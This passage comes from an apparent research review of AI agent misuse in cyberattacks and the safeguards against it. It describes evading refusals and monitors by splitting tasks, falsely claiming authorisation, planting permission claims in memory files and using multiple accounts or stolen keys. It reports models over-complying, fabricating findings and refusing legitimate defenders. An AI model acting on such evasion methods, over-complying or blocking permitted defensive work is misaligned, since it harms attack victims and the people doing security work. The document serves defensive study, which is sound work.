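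Other users wrote their claims of permission into the agent's memory files, so that it would read them at the start of every session. In the earlier tests of memory files, a third party planted the instructions. Here the user controls the file, so ranking instructions by their source gives the agent no reason to distrust it.

### Honest users in attackers' logs

Even with the full conversation, Talos sometimes couldn't tell whether a user was an attacker. The Portuguese-speaking tester worked on a test version of one application and had a report attributed to a security company, which suggests he was a paid consultant. But he also tested passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that it didn't belong to his target. The model was also inconsistent. It asked for written authorisation before it would run one exploit against a live website, but elsewhere it carried out attacks after the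 user briefly claimed to own the site.

Another user in the collection seemed legitimate. He had joined a company's private bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and had given the agent a list of permitted and forbidden targets. The agent cooperated and catalogued more than 40 findings. Counting this as a guardrail failure would be a mistake, and an accurate refusal rate for attackers would exclude him.

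Finding an agent on an attacker's machine doesn't prove that it helped with the attack. Talos found AI throughout the servers of someone who mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The recovered conversations showed the agent doing system administration but did not directly connect it to the mining tools.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

AI developers can see misuse that leaves no log on an exposed server. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

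The attackers combined the two methods that the earlier tests examined separately. Their software split each attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing.

Anthropic says that this let Claude carry out parts of the attacks without seeing the wider malicious context. The missing context explains only some of what Claude did. In the same report, Anthropic says that Claude kept track of operations across sessions lasting several days, and that it went through one company's stolen data, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. An authorised tester might show a client which records an intruder could reach, but would have little reason to sort them by intelligence value.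 By that stage, a competent person in Claude's position would probably have asked questions, so the campaign seems to involve over-compliance as well as missing information.

### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation and deciding which data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

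The estimate rests on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage. It does give two examples with times. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The largest human share of the working time consistent with these ranges is about 14% in both cases:

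$$\frac{10}{60+10} = \frac{20}{120+20} \approx 14\%.$$

The examples fit the estimate, but Anthropic presumably chose them to illustrate it. A share of time or actions also doesn't measure how much someone contributed. An attacker might take only five minutes to select the victim and approve the break-in, but hours of scanning depend on those decisions.

Claude also made errors that limited its usefulness to the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, so running the campaign took more human effort than the approval steps alone. These errors slowed the attackers down by accident, and a more accurate model would make fewer of them.

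### Detection and evidence

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. This suggests that the accumulated activity exposed the attackers even though single requests had looked acceptable. The company then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It doesn't say how long the campaign had been running, what set off the alert or how many requests Claude had refused.

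Outsiders can check very little of this account. It names no victims, reproduces none of the conversations, gives no evidence for the attribution to China, and lists none of the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers. Anthropic also concludes that defenders should use more AI, which suits its business. None of this makes the report false, and a company has little to gain from inventing a case where its own product helped spies. But the 80% to 90% figure deserves less confidence than the fact that Claude took part in real intrusions.

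In an earlier data extortion case, which Anthropic reported in August 2025, the attacker entered networks through compromised remote-access connections. The attacker used Claude for "vibe hacking", giving it general goals and letting it work out the details. Anthropic says people directed those operations much more closely than in GTG-1002.

By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the GTG-1002 way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, who attacked political organisations and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform. It also describes a group, including two undergraduates, that targeted roughly fifty organisations. Unlike the GTG-1002 report, it includes technical indicators for several of the groups, so other security teams can check some of its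 claims against their own data.

### When defenders can't get help

Refusals and blocks can hinder people responding to an attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted language models to help reconstruct the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

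Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and said the models had "refused a large part of that work". It isn't clear how many of these failures were model refusals and how many were blocks by separate software.

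Refusals didn't hinder the intruding model, though nobody had jailbroken it. Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that the incident had happened during one of its model evaluations. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and SANS Institute, a security training organisation, explains that they were running with reduced refusals for cyber tasks. The incident therefore isn't evidence of how easily attackers get past refusals, but it is good evidence of the harm done by blocking defenders.

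OALABS Research had similar trouble on a smaller scale when its researchers used Claude to build a tool for sorting the attacker's logs and triggered several policy violations. The attacker had triggered only ten in more than 1,000 sessions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers don't say how many requests they made or whether they used the same version of Claude.

Defenders might do worse because anyone investigating an attack has to submit the evidence as it is, including the malicious commands, often in large quantities. An attacker can describe each step in ordinary terms and reveal only what the agent needs to know. A safeguard that classifies text by its content may therefore rate the investigator's request as much more dangerous than any of the requests that produced the attack.

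Cisco Talos calls this burden on defenders a "safety penalty". An editor's note in the OALABS report argues against making refusals stricter, because an attacker could probably do the same work with a less restrictive model. The Telegram case supports that argument. Hugging Face says its experience is no reason to remove safeguards from commercial models, and recommends that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own machines.

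That advice suits a company with its own AI hardware and expertise better than a small business. Besides avoiding refusals, it keeps sensitive data in-house. The stolen credentials in the logs, for example, never had to leave Hugging Face's systems. Neither Hugging Face nor OALABS measured a false refusal rate, and defenders who get help without difficulty have little reason to write about it.

### Why a session count isn't a jailbreak rate

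Recovered logs come disproportionately from careless attackers. The attacker in the OALABS case put his tools on somebody else's server, and Talos relied on files that hackers had exposed by mistake. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an operation with more than 900 successful exploits, which researchers also documented from an exposed server. An attacker who wiped the machine or never exposed it would not appear in these collections.

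Logs also come disproportionately from attackers who got somewhere. An agent that refuses someone's first request may leave no victim, no stolen server and nothing for an investigator to find. Those who succeed keep going and produce far more sessions. Suppose an agent refuses a share $q$ of attackers, who give up after one session, while each of the others runs $k$ sessions without a refusal. The share of all sessions that contain a refusal is then

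$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)k}.$$

If an agent stops 90% of attackers in their first session and the rest run 1,000 sessions each, only about 0.9% of sessions contain a refusal, which is close to the apparent 1% in the OALABS logs. An agent that stopped nobody but refused once in every hundred sessions would produce nearly the same figure, so we can't tell from the logs which kind of agent the attackers were using.

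Sessions also vary too much in length to be a consistent unit. The Portuguese-speaking tester's 64 sessions contained a little over 500 commands. In another case from Talos, a Chinese-speaking user described his work as a hacking contest while getting an agent to find ways into live camera feeds. His two sessions contained more than 4,200 actions. One refusal per session would interrupt the first user about once every eight commands and the second about once every 2,100 actions.

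Developers have more complete records, but they report only the misuse they detect. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic finds cases through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. It then chooses which ones to describe, and warns in its September 2026 report that the cases "aren't typical misuse". Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but Anthropic may also have missed some activity, and Mythos was open only to approved users.

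Attackers are harder to detect when they use stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service. The French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign for a month on other people's keys. The provider sees such activity under a legitimate customer's name, possibly mixed with that customer's own work. One attacker can also use several accounts, so providers can't count attackers by counting banned accounts.

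In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is large for incident data, but it leaves out attackers whom Anthropic didn't detect and those who gave up after a refusal before doing enough to be banned.

Refusals missing from these records make agents look easier to misuse than they are. Some successful attacks are missing too, which hides part of the harm. The confirmed breaches are therefore best treated as a minimum count of successful attacks. They can't be turned into a success rate because the number of attempts is unknown.

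Anthropic could narrow the gap by publishing how many of the 832 accounts were refused help before being banned, and how many of those later got the same help. That would show how often refusals stopped persistent attackers whom Anthropic eventually caught. Attackers who left after a single refusal would be much harder to count, because to the developer they look like honest users who asked an awkward question and went elsewhere.

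## Tests of safeguards beyond refusal

A model decides whether to refuse based on what it detects in one context window. Other safeguards prompt the model to examine that window more carefully, or use information from outside it, such as the user's earlier sessions or proof of identity. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, even if an attack goes undetected. Researchers have tested extra instructions and monitors in some detail, but there is much less public evidence on identity checks and bans because only the developers can see how each account behaves.

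### Telling the agent to check first

The easiest safeguard to add is a paragraph in the system prompt. Saha and colleagues added one to OpenHands, instructing the agent to look for possible harm in the request, then in the project files, and to refuse if it found any. They tested it with one model from each of five families on the multi-file projects in JAWS-Bench, where agents had complied most often.

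Compliance fell by about 19 to 43 percentage points for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B, but hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. The instruction gave the models no new facts about the task, so some of the first four models' earlier compliance came from not using evidence already in the folder.

The models still complied with many of the harmful tasks. Compliance fell most for Mistral Large, from 75% to about 32%. GPT-4.1 started at 97% and fell by no more than Mistral Large did, so it still complied with at least about 54% of the tasks. Qwen3-235B stayed near 89%.

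Saha and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They report compliance but not how often the agents still produced working malware. They also included no legitimate tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agents wrongly refuse. An agent that refuses anything that could create a security risk might also refuse to write a password-testing tool for a company's own security team.

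Li and colleagues, who also tested harmful tasks spread over several turns, proposed more specific instructions called ToolShield. Before deployment, an agent explores its tools and records lessons about how each could cause harm. The harness then keeps those lessons in the context window throughout every task. Li and colleagues report that one model's lessons also help other models, including stronger ones.

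*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* re-tested ToolShield on the same tasks. Average attack success fell from 84% to 55%, close to the 30-point reduction that Li and colleagues reported. The paper's own method, DART, lowered it to 25%. DART intervenes only when a task seems to be drifting towards harm, and it identifies for the model which part of the context contributed. Since the paper counts every response that isn't a refusal as a success, these figures don't show how much damage either method prevented.

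DART's extra refusals seem to cost something. The agents' utility score was 85% with DART and 91% with ToolShield. If that score is roughly the share of legitimate tasks completed, and one task in 1,000 is malicious, the number of additional legitimate tasks lost for each additional attack refused is

$$\frac{91-85}{55-25} \times \frac{999}{1} \approx 200.$$

That would be a poor tradeoff for the general public, though it could make sense for an agent with access to a hospital's systems. DART's developers also ran the comparison, so independent researchers need to repeat it.

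### Safety classifiers

Developers don't train a safety classifier to finish programming tasks, so it doesn't face the agent's conflict between helping and refusing. But a classifier that reads one request at a time is missing the same information as an agent that sees only that request, as the DecompBench results showed.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how much extra training could help. They wrote hazardous questions, mostly about biology, that strong models refused and weak models couldn't answer. They then had a weak model split these questions into harmless-looking pieces. For comparison, they also split questions from the same fields that models answer freely.

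Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the split questions. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so random guessing would get 0.5. After training on examples of the same attacks, the classifier's AUC rose to 0.89 on jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on the split questions.

The training helped with both, but the split questions remained harder to detect. A deployed classifier might do worse, because real attackers don't provide examples of their prompts in advance. But the harmless prompts in this test also covered hazardous subjects, and most requests to a coding agent would be easier to recognize as harmless.

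A classifier can also stop honest work without helping the user finish it some other way. *The Verifier Tax* measured this with simulated airline and retail tasks. Checks during the task intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but agents rarely went on to reach the goal within the rules. This doesn't matter when the task is malicious, but an honest user whose agent takes one forbidden step may be left with a half-finished job.

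The two models in that test, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, are fairly small, and stronger agents may recover better. Recovery also depends on whether the agent can continue after a block. When Anthropic's safeguards interrupted Claude Opus 4.8 in MobileCybench, they usually ended the run, so this stronger model could not try another approach.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

A sequential monitor reads a conversation as it grows and updates its judgement after each step. It isn't subject to the limit on rules that judge single steps, as long as the conversation contains enough of the attack.

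In 2025, Yueh-Han and colleagues built monitors of this kind that use the stream of user requests. They found that mixing unrelated harmless requests into the stream made an attack harder to recognise. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reuses their 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences and nine of their monitor prompts. A language model turned each sequence into a full agent conversation with simulated tool results.

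The benchmark also measures when the first warning comes. It counts a warning as well timed if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the attack. The table shows results for monitors running on Gemma 4 26B, with each monitor's false alarms capped at 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | Split attacks caught | First warning well timed | AUC on prompt injection |
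|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| The whole conversation, for overall intent | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Suspicious extracts from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |
| User requests and tool results (a Yueh-Han prompt) | 94% | 14% | 0.51 |

Reading the whole conversation raised the share of attacks caught from 78% to as much as 96%. But 78% is already high for a monitor that sees one message at a time, so the individual steps in these attacks probably reveal more than those in DecompBench. The results may not carry over to better-disguised attacks.

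Most of the badly timed warnings came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early warning is better than a late one, and some of the early ones came only one message before the window opened. But a monitor that reacts to preparation is more likely to interrupt honest users, because their work often starts the same way.

A monitor designed for one threat can be useless against another. Monitors that judged the overall intent of the user's requests did about as well as chance on prompt injection, where those requests are harmless and the harmful instruction arrives in a tool result. Monitors that judged the agent's current action worked against both prompt injection and split attacks, in which a harmful task is divided across several requests. On split attacks, they did almost as well as the monitors that judged intent.

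False alarms are the main obstacle to using such monitors for blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches 96% of attacks but also flags 10% of harmless conversations, fewer than one in 100 of its warnings would be correct. At that setting, a warning could justify a closer look by a second system but not an automatic refusal.

With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and so did no harm. The benchmark counts these flags as errors, but a developer looking for persistent attackers might want them, since someone whose harmful request was refused may try again.

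All of these results come from synthetic conversations written by one model. Language models also labelled the message where the harm began, and two of them chose the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 conversations they both labelled. The choice of message affects the timing figures but not the overall detection rates. The test also used fixed conversations, so no attacker could respond to a warning.

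### Monitors that follow a user

If an attacker starts a new session for each step, a provider can still put the steps together by linking sessions from the same account. However, a busy user's history may be too long for a monitor to read.

Brown and colleagues compared two ways for a monitor to choose which requests to keep. A monitor that reads only the most recent requests loses evidence of an attack as ordinary requests replace it. Their alternative scores every request, stores up to 30 of the most suspicious ones for each user, and gives that list to a language model to judge. It works if an attacker's requests look slightly more suspicious than ordinary ones, even when none is suspicious enough to block.

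With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the list raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. The smaller Llama Guard model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, despite extra training. Spotting a pattern across 30 requests seems to take a more capable model than scoring them one at a time.

False alarms were very common here too. When one in 100 of an attacker's requests was harmful and the monitor caught 90% of attackers, only 13% of its flags were correct. For a monitor that judged requests one by one, only 1.5% were correct.

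The remaining 87% must be the share of flags that fell on harmless users, because in every row of the results it is exactly one minus the share of correct flags. Brown and colleagues label it a false positive rate, which would mean that the monitor flagged 87% of harmless users, a worse result. Banning everyone the monitor flagged would still affect almost seven harmless users for each attacker, and more if attackers were rarer than in the test.

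### Attacks spread over many accounts

A list of each user's suspicious requests helps much less when an attacker opens several accounts, as Brown and colleagues and Kothamasu and colleagues point out. Davis Brown later worked on this problem with a different team, in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). They first built an attack to test defences against. One model had the full aim and gave narrow tasks to separate GPT-5.2 agents, none of which saw that aim.

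The coordinating model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that an attacker can run privately. In a standard agent harness, it solved none of a set of hard security exercises, but it solved 37% to 40% of them when it could delegate to GPT-5.2. A standard monitor caught nearly all attacks split within one conversation, but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

Their defence looks for related requests across all accounts. It gives each request an ordinary suspicion score, then adds the conversation to the group of earlier conversations it most resembles. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The system compares each request with a summary of each group rather than with every past conversation, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

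| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The gain is modest. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, which may be why the standard monitor did so much better here than in the first test. The larger test had 272 harmful and 27,200 benign conversations, so wrongly refusing 1.5% of the benign ones means about 400 wrong refusals. Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as benign traffic grows, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one.

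The benign conversations were mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, so the monitor mainly had to tell hacking apart from other work. Telling an attacker apart from an authorised security tester would be much harder. The per-user test drew its harmless questions from the same hazardous fields as its harmful ones, which probably explains part of its higher false-alarm rate.

Linking accounts also stopped attacks sooner. One measure of the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4. An attacker might still steal a database in 25 steps, so the improvement matters most for long campaigns.

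Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked, using 1,159 user IDs. They found ways to keep related requests apart, and the team changed the design in response. The monitor caught 82% of sessions in which testers tried to mislead it. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks it wasn't designed for, because people who switched accounts tended to reuse versions of the same attack. Brown and colleagues accept that someone who works hard enough to disguise the steps can still get some of them through.

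This kind of monitor creates a privacy problem that tests don't measure. It compares strangers' conversations, and it may block an innocent programmer's request because it resembles several suspicious ones from other accounts. The programmer would have no way of knowing why.

A provider also can't see another company's traffic, so an attacker who splits the steps of a task evenly between two providers leaves each with half the evidence. Providers can share technical traces after an investigation, as Anthropic did in its September 2026 report, but that helps more against future attacks than against the one in progress.

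### Approved access for security work

A provider can also ask for better evidence of who the user is. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve some abilities for approved users, as with Astra's most advanced cyber features and the Mythos models.

Approval can be much better evidence than a user's claim to be a security tester. Suppose one security user in 1,000 is an attacker, and that 2% of attackers and 50% of honest testers could get approval. These figures are invented, but they show how the check works. The odds that an approved user is an attacker are

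$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.02}{0.50} \approx \frac{1}{25{,}000}.$$

The odds that a user without approval is an attacker are about one in 510, only twice what they were before the check. Lack of approval is therefore weak evidence of malice, although approval is strong evidence of honesty. A provider that blocked security work for everyone without approval would stop 98% of attackers, but also half of the honest testers.

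The honest testers who missed out on approval would probably be students, hobbyists and staff at small companies, who have less evidence of their legitimacy to show a provider than an established security firm does. Approval also needs to be fast. Hugging Face's staff needed help while investigating a break-in, and a week-long approval process would have been useless to them.

An identity check also provides little information about the target. An approved tester can attack a company that never hired him, and a criminal can steal an approved user's account. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys, so identity checks would have verified the keys' owners rather than the hacktivist. Approved accounts therefore still need monitoring, especially because they can use the most dangerous features.

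### Bans and how late they come

Bans let a provider act on evidence that builds up too slowly to justify blocking any single request. But the attacker may already have done damage before the ban, as in the successful GTG-1002 intrusions.

A banned attacker can come back. If it takes $T$ days to detect and ban an account and $c$ days to set up a working replacement, the attacker is active for a share

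$$\frac{T}{T+c}$$

of the time. With ten days to detection and one day to return, that is 91%. Cutting detection to one day would lower it to 50%, and so would making each return take ten days.

Brown and colleagues suggest making it harder for banned users to return by strengthening identity or payment checks, like those banks must run on new customers. They add that a burst of new accounts can itself look suspicious. Both measures work best against people who need many accounts. Someone who needs an agent for only one afternoon may finish before being banned.

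Wrong bans are worse for honest users than wrong refusals. A programmer can reword a refused request in a few seconds, but a banned programmer may lose access to a tool they need for work. Providers therefore have good reason to require more evidence for a ban than for a refusal, even though waiting for it gives real attackers more time.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Sandboxes mostly protect the user, so they help against prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent without internet access can't follow a planted instruction to send private files to a stranger. But the protection depends on the settings. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Codex Desktop's sandbox and approval settings stopped none of the attacks.

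A malicious user who runs the agent on his own machine can usually change those settings. The attacker in the OALABS case, for example, controlled the server where his agents ran, so no one could rely on his harness to restrain him.

A sandbox on the provider's servers is harder to get around, but the user can still download the code and run it elsewhere. In JAWS-Bench, restricted network access didn't stop agents from writing harmful code that ran.

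Network limits also can't separate good from bad uses of a service that the agent needs. In DecompBench, the agents had access to the database and the file store because ordinary office work there requires both. Blocking those services would have stopped many of the attacks, but also most legitimate jobs. For programmers, a strict limit often prevents the agent from installing a missing package or reading current documentation. Allowing a few trusted sites reduces this problem but gives attackers a few possible routes out.

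### The limit set by open models

When people download a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, and run the model themselves, they bypass every safeguard on the provider's servers. The provider cannot screen their requests with a classifier or ban their accounts. The weights still contain the model's trained refusals, but Brown and colleagues note that modest additional training can remove them.

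Safeguards on a closed model can therefore prevent only the harm that an attacker couldn't do with an open one. Brown and colleagues call this difference misuse uplift. For a set of harmful tasks $T$, it is

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the closed model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the open model completes alone.

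The evaluation used 50 multiple-choice biology questions. In the main test, the open model had only 7 billion parameters and did no better than guessing on its own. Splitting the questions and sending the pieces to GPT-5 raised the open model's score to as much as 51%, although GPT-5 answered only about 1% of the original questions when asked directly. Later runs of the test used larger open models.

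| Open model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |

GPT-5 added 37 percentage points to Llama's score but nothing to Qwen3's, so GPT-5's safeguards would have prevented no additional harm on these questions from an attacker who already had Qwen3. Gemini 2.5 still added 12 points to Qwen3's score.

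The gains for Llama and Kimi are probably too high, because both refused some of the questions when asked directly. Without those refusals, they would do better alone and need less help. Qwen3's gain may be too low, because the correct answers were the ones that Qwen3 and two other models agreed on.

These questions also test knowledge, while a break-in takes many steps that depend on one another. On a small set of cybersecurity questions, the closed models added less than they did in biology, partly because they refused fewer of the questions. But in the test of distributed attacks, an open model solved none of the hard exercises alone and more than a third with GPT-5.2's help. Safeguards on GPT-5.2 could therefore have prevented a good deal of this uplift.

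Brown and colleagues cite an estimate that open models have trailed closed ones by at least six months. If so, safeguards on a closed model mostly delay misuse until an open model catches up. Software companies can use that time to fix the weaknesses that the closed model can find.

An attacker with equally good weights might still want the closed product for its speed. Brown and colleagues give the example of someone whose own computer produces one token per second, while the provider's hardware runs the same model at 100 tokens per second. A task that takes an agent two hours on the provider's servers would take more than eight days on the attacker's machine.
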